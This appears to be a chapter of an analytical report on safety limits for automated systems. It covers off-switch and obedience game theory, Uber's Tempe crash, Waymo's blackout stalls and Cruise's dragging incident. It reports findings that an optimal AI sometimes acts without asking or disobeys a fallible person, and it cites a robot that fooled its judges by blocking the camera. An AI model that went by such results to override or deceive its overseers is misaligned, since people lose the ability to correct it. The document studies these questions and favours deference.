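Another common limit is to make a system ask a person before it acts. In the harm model, this shifts some errors from the system to the person, so the benefit depends on how good that person's judgement is. Game theory has some exact results on this.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth zero. The action is worth some amount *U* to the person, which may be negative. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, who knows *U*, but the robot has only a range of guesses about it. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best choice without help is:

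Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E means the average over the robot's guesses, and π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*.

A perfectly rational person allows the action when *U* is zero or more and stops it otherwise. In that case Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or bad. Because the person stops only bad actions, the robot has no reason to disable its off switch, even if it is fairly sure that the action is good.

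Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the game. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is more confident. It should still ask, but it gains very little by doing so, because asking is worth 40.5 and booking outright is worth 40.

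The result changes when the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They also show that a robot that is certain of *U* should defer only to a perfectly rational person. For a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, they found that the case for waiting weakens as the person's errors increase and strengthens as the robot becomes less sure. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any pattern of human error. Their calculation implies that, when the robot would otherwise act, waiting is better if:

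chance the action is bad × average harm × chance the person stops it > chance the action is good × average benefit × chance the person wrongly blocks it

For the confident assistant, the booking has a 10 per cent chance of being bad, with an average harm of 5, and a 90 per cent chance of being good, with an average benefit of 45. If its owner gives the wrong answer with probability ε in either case, asking is better only when 0.5 × (1 − ε) is greater than 40.5 × ε. Neth puts the limit at about 1.2 per cent, above which the assistant does better by booking without asking. By the same calculation, the less confident assistant should keep asking unless its owner is wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time.

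A weaker system therefore has more reason to defer, even to a fairly unreliable person, but it will do so only if it recognises its own weakness. If a cap removes knowledge but leaves confidence unchanged, the system will defer too rarely. Making every system very unsure of itself would not solve this, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

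*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes a series of orders from a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. The robot works out the person's preferences from the orders so far, then decides whether to obey. The paper compares this robot's results with those of one that always obeys, and proves that the best possible robot obeys blindly only if the person is perfectly rational. With an imperfect person, it can do better by sometimes disobeying. For example, the paper suggests that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

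That result holds for a robot with an accurate picture of what people might want. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose picture was wrong, in tests where each action had ten features that mattered to the person, as speed and comfort might matter to a passenger. Robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have but still did better than if they had always obeyed. Robots that were missing some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. One remedy is for the robot to obey the first ten orders while checking whether its own reasoning can account for them. If it often cannot, the robot has probably overlooked something the person cares about and should keep obeying. The researchers conclude that designers should, for now, "err on the side of obedience".

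The finding about missing features applies to capability caps because a limit on a system's knowledge or inputs can hide from the system something that matters to the people it serves. The system then becomes worse at judging when to overrule them, so developers who impose such a limit should usually also reduce its authority to do so.

Limiting a system's information does not reliably make it more deferential. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the off-switch game in which the person and the AI each know things the other does not. In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, but only the user knows which system the computer runs.

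| User's system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. The pair do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, because running old code gains more when it works than it loses when it fails. So in the best arrangement the assistant sometimes acts without permission, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

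Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human or the AI less information can never improve the best result the two could achieve together. They also constructed a game in which an AI that knows less defers to the human less often under the best policy. Such cases may be rare, but they show that a developer can't assume a less informed system will defer more.

These games are limited because the robot in all of them is trying to do what is best for the person. A person's approval is more useful if the system might have other goals, because it can also stop the system from pursuing them. The 1.2 per cent limit is therefore too strict for a system whose goals are in doubt. Neth takes the result as a warning for the same reason. A robot with strange beliefs about what people want could dismiss their objections as mistakes and carry on, and would see nothing wrong with its reasoning. Until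 testing shows that a system can tell a mistaken order from a correct one, it is safer to make it defer and to make sure that the person is competent to decide.

### The "dangerous valley"

Partial safety measures can also increase harm by changing what people decide to deploy. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley" problem. Their argument is about alignment, which they define as how far a system acts as its developer intended, rather than about capability. When alignment is very poor, even a selfish developer will keep the system off the market, because an accident would hurt the developer too much. When alignment is very good, deployment is mostly safe for everyone. In between, the risk may be low enough for the developer to profit but still too high for society, since other people bear much of the harm. The measured rise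 and fall in safety as a medical system becomes more restrained is a separate effect.

Guest and colleagues' reasoning also applies to capability caps, though they do not discuss them. Suppose a developer would gain 150 units from launching a new service and would bear a quarter of any harm. Nobody else gains, and nobody is harmed if the service never launches. The uncapped system, with 100,000 units of possible damage, has an expected harm of 1,100. The developer's share is 275, so it does not launch. Capping the system but keeping its job the same reduces the expected harm to 420 and the developer's share to 105. The developer now launches, and society loses 270 overall. If the developer also confines the system to the easier half of the job and pays people to handle the rest, the expected harm falls to 145 and the launch becomes slightly worthwhile for society too.

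The cap in this example makes the system itself safer, but it leads to more harm because the developer would not have deployed the uncapped system. This is a good argument for having someone other than the developer approve risky deployments, and Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, but it doesn't count for much against safety measures in general. Guest and colleagues expect that institutions can manage the problem well enough for alignment work to remain highly beneficial.

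They also warn about a "false sense of security", where a measure makes a system look safer than it is. In one case they cite, a robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the camera and the object, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Caps carry a similar risk if a regulator or buyer sees that a system is limited and asks fewer questions about whether it can still do its job.

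*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more radical argument, using the example of a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip and lets her climb higher, which makes the fall worse. Safety measures might similarly delay an AI system's first serious failure until the system is more powerful. The argument assumes that failure is inevitable, which is far from clear. It also works better against measures that let developers keep building stronger systems than against capability caps, because a cap that holds limits how powerful a system can be when it fails.

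## Removing an action the system may need in an emergency

A self-driving car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash, so hard braking is an obvious action to restrict. Uber restricted it in its test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, one of those cars encountered a situation that required hard braking.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph on a dry, lit road when its radar first detected the woman with the bicycle, about 107 metres ahead. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk. NTSB investigators used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

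| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
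| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; recognised an emergency and held back its braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator took the steering wheel |

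The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of driving along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but each reclassification discarded the positions that showed this.

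Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although its test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators said they met such pedestrians. These were weaknesses in perception, not safety limits. Because of them, the software recognised the emergency with only 1.2 seconds left. From then on, the outcome depended on what Uber allowed the software to do with the brakes.

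### The limits on braking

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the accident report, the software could slow the car by at most 7 m/s² (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity). Uber also limited "jerk", which is how quickly deceleration could change, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the software would need 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its maximum.

If avoiding a crash required more than either limit allowed, the software classed the situation as an emergency and held back its planned braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but she received no alert when the second began.

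If the danger was still there afterwards, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could prevent the crash. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it braked more gently when a crash was unavoidable than when it could still prevent one.

Uber used the delay to keep false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

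Volvo's emergency braking was off for two technical reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both sent commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems before testing resumed in December 2018. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies agreed when each system would have priority.

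### What harder braking could have done

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the limits mattered. From 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second), the car covered about 18.7 metres in the second of suppression and 3.6 metres in the last 0.2 seconds, so it was about 22.3 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. A car that brakes steadily over a known distance reaches the end of it at a speed given by:

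final speed² = starting speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance

If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from 19.3 m/s, its speed after 22.3 metres would have been √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3), or about 7.8 m/s (17.5 mph). Tempe police calculated that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road.

| Response | Speed on reaching the woman |
|---|---|
| No braking | 43 mph |
| What happened | 39 mph |
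| 7 m/s² at once | 17.5 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | The car stops about 1.6 metres short |
| 0.92 g, but only after the second of suppression | 36 mph |
| Braking at once, within Uber's jerk limit | 35 mph |

The car had to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. The road allowed this but Uber's software did not, so the software treated the crash as unavoidable. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would still have reduced the car's energy at impact to about a fifth of what it actually was.

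Removing the suppression would not have achieved this by itself, as the bottom row of the table shows. Under the jerk limit, the braking would still have been building up when the car reached her. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³. With the new limit and the same maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², the car would have reached her at about 23 mph if it had braked immediately.

These figures are simplified. They are based on brakes that respond instantly, except where the jerk limit applies. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the full stop at 0.92 g would become a collision at about 14 mph. The figures also leave out the gentle braking already under way for a planned right turn, which is why the car hit her at 39 mph and not 43. If the software had built on that braking, the 35 mph in the last row would fall to about 30. Steering and the woman's own movement are left out too. A slower car would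 have given her more time to get clear. Braking at 7 m/s², for instance, it would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, enough for her to walk roughly another half-metre.

Volvo's simulation of its own system took her movement into account, using 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. Emergency braking, starting 1.4 seconds before the original impact, avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. In many cases the car did not need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

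The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Its results are also better than the system's stated limits would suggest. According to the NTSB, Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The car in Tempe was going slightly faster than 43 mph, and slowing it by 28 to 30 mph would have left it at about 14 to 16 mph.

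Independent testing gives some support to Volvo's results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The factory system would therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

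Volvo's system would also have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact, when she was looking down. When she looked up, about a second before impact, she took nearly a second to start steering. If she had reacted to the warning as quickly and braked fully, she would have needed about 21 metres to stop and would have had about 28. A startled person might well have taken longer to react.

Better perception would have helped most. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software, which kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. By Uber's account, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. With that much warning, the car would not have needed to brake hard.

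### The operator and the cause

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. She looked down for the last time about six seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin a response that prevented the crash.

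The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, and its failure to guard against people paying less attention to automation that usually works. It also listed weak oversight by Arizona's transport department and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

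That list does not name the braking rules. In a separate finding, the NTSB concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. It thought the suppression itself might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but it objected to combining that delay with not braking to reduce the crash's severity.

The NTSB did not blame the death on action suppression. But the operator's inattention was so dangerous partly because the design made her the main safeguard in an emergency. Uber had good reason to doubt that safeguard. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom reviewed the video from inside its cars. About five months before the crash, it also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The software still had to do all the driving, including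 avoiding collisions, even though Uber had limited its ability to act in an emergency.

### False alarms and missed emergencies

Making a system quicker to brake causes more errors of commission (braking for nothing) and fewer errors of omission (failing to brake for a real hazard). If *p* is the probability that a hazard is real, braking is worthwhile when:

*p* × harm that braking would prevent > (1 − *p*) × harm from a false stop

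Suppose that 99 out of every 100 emergencies a car detects are false. Braking for all of them is still worthwhile if the one real stop prevents more harm than the 99 false stops cause. That is plausible when the car detects a pedestrian on an empty road at night. It is much less plausible on a motorway with a lorry close behind, where a false stop could kill someone.

Uber had reason to worry about false stops. Before the Tempe crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed sudden braking, so it is unclear whether false alarms caused any of them.

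Waiting for more evidence can be a good response to this problem, because *p* usually becomes clearer with time. The danger of waiting depends on how far away the hazard is. At 43 mph, a car five seconds from a hazard has about 97 metres in which to stop and needs about 21 at 0.92 g, so it still has plenty of room after a one-second check uses up 19 metres. In Tempe, the car had 22.3 metres, too little for both the check and the stop. Uber's rule applied only when avoiding a crash already required unusually hard or sudden braking, which is when a second's delay is most dangerous.

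The false-alarm argument is also much weaker once the check is over. By 0.2 seconds before impact, the software had spent a second verifying the hazard and still predicted a collision. Ruling out hard braking at that point could still have prevented some unnecessary stops, but it mostly gave up the chance to make the predicted collision less severe.

Suppression makes most sense when false detections usually clear up quickly, a false stop would be dangerous and another safeguard is ready to act. If Volvo's emergency braking had stayed on, for example, the one-second delay in Uber's software would have been much easier to defend. A car can also brake moderately while it checks a detection, then brake harder or release the brakes. Braking at a steady 3.5 m/s², half of Uber's maximum, would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe to about 33 mph under the same assumptions as before. This is a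 modest gain, but moderate braking would do less harm in a false alarm than a full emergency stop.

Better perception can reduce both kinds of error. After the crash, Uber phased out action suppression, raised the jerk limit and allowed the software to brake hard even if a crash was unavoidable. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not led to any more hard braking than before. This is weak evidence that the same would have been true on the road in Tempe, because Uber had also improved the rest of the software and was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

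The lower speed was itself a useful limit because it made stopping in time easier. With the same 1.2 seconds of warning, a car at 25 mph has about 13.4 metres to stop. Braking at 7 m/s² with the newer jerk limit, it needs about 10.8 metres. The same maximum deceleration would therefore be high enough on the slower road, though it was too low for the road in Tempe.

### Cars that brake too readily

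Recent recalls show that false braking causes crashes. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles in the United States because their collision-avoidance systems could brake earlier than drivers expected. Hyundai had received 376 reports about the system in 18 months, according to its filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, 2026). Four reports described crashes in which a vehicle following closely hit the back of a Hyundai, allegedly causing four injuries. Hyundai had confirmed no deaths.

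Hyundai attributed the problem to camera software that was "conservatively tuned", which in this case meant quick to brake. Uber, as a precaution, had made its software slower to brake. It is hard to judge how safe a cautious setting is without knowing which error it is meant to prevent.

The fault was also hard to detect. Hyundai opened its investigation in January 2025 but did not reproduce the problem in its own vehicles until June. The company estimated that only 1 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

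Australia has a related recall of 36,496 Tucsons. The government's notice, *Hyundai Motor Company*, describes a system that may keep braking after the danger has passed. General Motors has made more progress on its recall of 55,755 vehicles whose emergency brakes could come on unexpectedly. It had fixed 51,920 of them by April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026).

We cannot tell from these figures whether the cars would have been safer without automatic braking. Drivers report stops that nearly caused a crash, but few would report one that prevented a crash. Hyundai's remedy keeps the emergency braking but changes when it starts. This is usually a better first response to false alarms than removing the action, provided the manufacturer checks that the new setting does not miss more real hazards.

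### A shuttle that could only stop

Stopping is the usual fallback for an automated vehicle, but it does not help much if the danger is moving towards the vehicle. NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* describes a crash in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, a small driverless shuttle's first day of carrying passengers. The shuttle came up behind a lorry reversing into an alley. It detected the lorry 45 metres away, began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres short, as its makers had programmed it to. The lorry kept moving, and eleven seconds later its front tyre hit the shuttle, causing minor damage and no injuries.

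The shuttle "did what it was supposed to do", as city officials said (Fortune, 2017), but that was not enough. The officials also said that the lorry would have avoided the accident if it had had the same sensors. The shuttle could not leave its planned path, and it did not back away. It had no steering wheel or pedals. An attendant could drive it with a hand-held controller, but the controller was in a closed storage space at one end of the cabin. The attendant considered using it but felt there was too little time, and Keolis, the operating company, did not intend manual control for emergencies.

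The NTSB concluded that the lorry driver probably caused the accident by reversing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away. It listed the attendant's inability to take manual control in an emergency as a contributing factor.

Someone on board could have made the shuttle reverse, and eleven seconds might have been enough time, but the controller was out of reach. Because the shuttle was not allowed to reverse by itself, it could not reverse at all without the controller. Letting it reverse by itself would not necessarily have been safer, since it might have backed into a pedestrian or another car.

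The controller also operated the horn. Without the horn, the attendant and passengers waved at the driver, and the attendant hit the window with his palm. A needless blast of the horn does almost no harm, so there was little reason to make it hard to reach. After the crash, Keolis told its attendants to take the controller out at the start of every trip and keep it within reach.

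## Making the system stop, ask or hand over to a person

The shuttle in Las Vegas could respond to danger only by stopping, and it depended on its attendant for anything else. Most limited systems similarly fall back on stopping, asking a person for a decision, or handing over to someone who is supposed to be watching.

A designer who makes a system stop assumes that stopping is safe. It usually is for a program that pays invoices, but often isn't for a car in the middle of a junction. Asking works only if someone is free to answer and has enough information to answer well. Handing over works only if the person is alert and has time to take control. These assumptions hold on most days, so ordinary use gives little warning of when they will fail.

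### Asking for help in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo's driverless taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new. During a blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, Waymo reported three days later in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting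 cars added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. A car that asks for confirmation stays where it is until someone answers, which usually happens promptly. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of the company's cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, around sunset, requests rose far above their usual level, though Waymo does not say whether darkness was a cause. The company suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

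Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* gives a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stop as a separate car.

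According to the same page, a summary of a city hearing in March 2026, at least three stopped Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. These errors of omission delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars were able to cross dark junctions, and for most of the afternoon the rule requiring confirmation limited only their authority to do so. Once nobody could answer in time, the rule also took away their ability to cross.

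Waymo responded by letting its cars make more decisions without remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces requests for remote assistance. It has also set up an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals. The company's director of product management said that cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic signals during a regionwide outage (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

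This is probably an improvement, but the evidence is incomplete. The safety benefit of the confirmations depends on how often a remote worker stopped a car from making a mistake. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives that figure or the number of the 7,000 crossings that a person confirmed.

### How a shared cause overwhelms the helpers

Some invented numbers show how a well-staffed help desk can fail. Suppose 1,000 cars each reach six dark signals an hour, and each request takes one minute to answer. The number of responders this keeps busy is:

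responders = cars × signals per hour × share of signals at which a car asks × minutes per answer ÷ 60

| How often a car asks | Requests per hour | Responders kept busy | Result with 20 responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of signals | 300 | 5 | Plenty to spare |
| 20% of signals | 1,200 | 20 | No slack at all |
| 30% of signals | 1,800 | 30 | Backlog grows by 600 requests an hour |

A company can't tell from its usual figures how much more often its cars will ask for help in a long blackout. If the cars got stuck for unrelated reasons, the total at the 5 per cent rate would nearly always be between 250 and 350 requests an hour. A company with 20 responders could answer 1,200, so it would seem to have about four times as many people as it needed. But a long blackout can make every junction harder at once, as night falls, traffic builds up and police officers start directing cars by hand, and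 requests then rise across the whole fleet.

The backlog would start growing at 600 an hour but then level off, because a waiting car makes no new requests. About 333 cars, a third of the fleet, would then be waiting, each for about 17 minutes. Real streets would probably be worse, since a waiting car also holds up the traffic behind it.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car separately. Smith speculated that poor handling of the queue might have made the delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would have.

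In the example, ten more responders would prevent the backlog, but most of them would have little to do on ordinary days. Answering each request in 40 seconds would also prevent it, but might make each check less careful. The company could instead halve the asking rate to 15 per cent, which would cut the load to 900 requests an hour. Waymo's regional marking also reduces requests, by giving many cars one piece of information that they would otherwise have to request separately. Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for Waymo's fleet because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for each car.

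### Stopping with a person under the car

When an automated car cannot continue driving, it tries to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", which in practice means a stable stop, preferably out of traffic. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that moving to reach that condition can be more dangerous than staying still.

That evening, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

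Cruise (2024) commissioned and released an investigation that included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car's response depended on where the software located the impact. A frontal collision with a person should have led to an emergency stop. After a side collision, which the software rated as less severe, the car was meant to pull over to the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the sensors that the software relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car.

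The car was already in the outermost lane, so even pulling over, which was the wrong response, should have left it where it was. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the car's position as a place to stop. Pulling over was meant to protect people by getting the car away from traffic, but choosing it safely required accurate information about the collision, which the car did not have.

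A cruder safeguard limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel turned out of step with the others, and the mismatch triggered a stop. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The safeguard worked because it did not depend on recognising her. One camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

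Koopman argues that "minimal risk condition" is a misleading name, since a stopped car is not necessarily in the least dangerous state available. He recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also considers a short wait for remote help justified, even if the car blocks the road. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, and one of them reported seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet, but by then the car was already pulling over.

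Waiting for a person would have been a good rule here, although it was a poor one in the blackout. A collision usually involves only one of a company's cars, so the remote staff are likely to be free, and a minute's delay does little harm compared with driving over someone. When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, it told NHTSA that its software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still.

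Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to get them moving quickly. That is conjecture, but the pressure is real, and it could lead designers to fix cars that stop too readily by making them move again too soon. Smith has spent several years trying to get a minimum standard added to the definition of a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane, in a way that a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, which means it still needs a person to take over. Waymo's cars are usually classed as level 4, which doesn't need one.

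Koopman also believes that Cruise removed its in-car safety drivers too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. This seems very likely, because almost anyone would notice that the car had run over a person. Koopman also thinks a safety driver might have braked before the collision. That is less certain, because it would have required close attention to a car that needed no help on most nights.

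### Watching a machine that usually works

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such attention is hard to sustain. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people to do the parts that could not be automated, watch the machine, and take over if it fails.

People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade without practice and automation removes most of the practice. An operator who has not been controlling the process has no up-to-date picture of it, and must build one when something has already gone wrong. The situation is probably unusual,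 so the operator may need more skill than someone who had been doing the job by hand.

Bainbridge also noted that if a computer makes decisions faster than people can, or takes more into account, nobody can verify each decision in time. The person supervising it can judge only whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

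Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. It does not mean that every improvement is self-defeating. The number of failures that get through is:

missed failures = failures × share that the person fails to catch

Suppose a system fails 10,000 times in a million hours and its supervisor misses 10 per cent of the failures, so 1,000 get through. An improved version fails only 5,000 times, but the supervisor relaxes and misses 30 per cent, so 1,500 get through. If the system fails only 100 times, even a supervisor who misses 95 per cent lets through 95. The danger is greatest when a system is reliable enough that people stop paying attention, but still fails often enough to need supervision. The Tempe operator, who was on her phone, was supervising a system of this kind.

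### Two crashes in hands-free mode

Many cars now offer partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford covered about 167 metres in the five seconds before the crash. Its driver spent most of that time looking at the central screen, probably for directions, and looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds.

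A camera was monitoring the driver's eyes, but the system classed him as attentive and gave no warning. It counted a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 96 per cent of the time without getting an alert.

Eight days later, another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing both their drivers. It was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the Ford's driver, who was probably also distracted by a phone. The monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight.

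Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. Like Uber, Ford was worried about false alarms, since the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at high speed and long range. But hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph. Between those speeds, Ford left it to the driver and a separate emergency braking system to spot a stopped car, and it told investigators that it would not expect the braking system to react in conditions like these. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

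The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers and found that they had relied too heavily on the automation. It also recommended federal guidelines for setting maximum speeds according to what these systems can do. Disabling hands-free driving above 65 mph would be one way to apply that principle. The system would not become reliable at detecting stopped vehicles at lower speeds, but the limit would remove a feature that encourages drivers to relax at speeds where part of the system is programmed to ignore those vehicles.

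### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

The strongest evidence so far comes from *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Cicchino mainly examined whether cars with partial automation crashed less per mile than similar cars with only the underlying safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. She used police reports of crashes in 17 US states between 2013 and 2022 involving model year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs.

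The table gives the crash rate with partial automation divided by the rate without it, so a figure below 1 means fewer crashes. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Cars and type of crash | Highways with limited access | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the car in front | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, drifting out of lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
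| BMW, drifting out of lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

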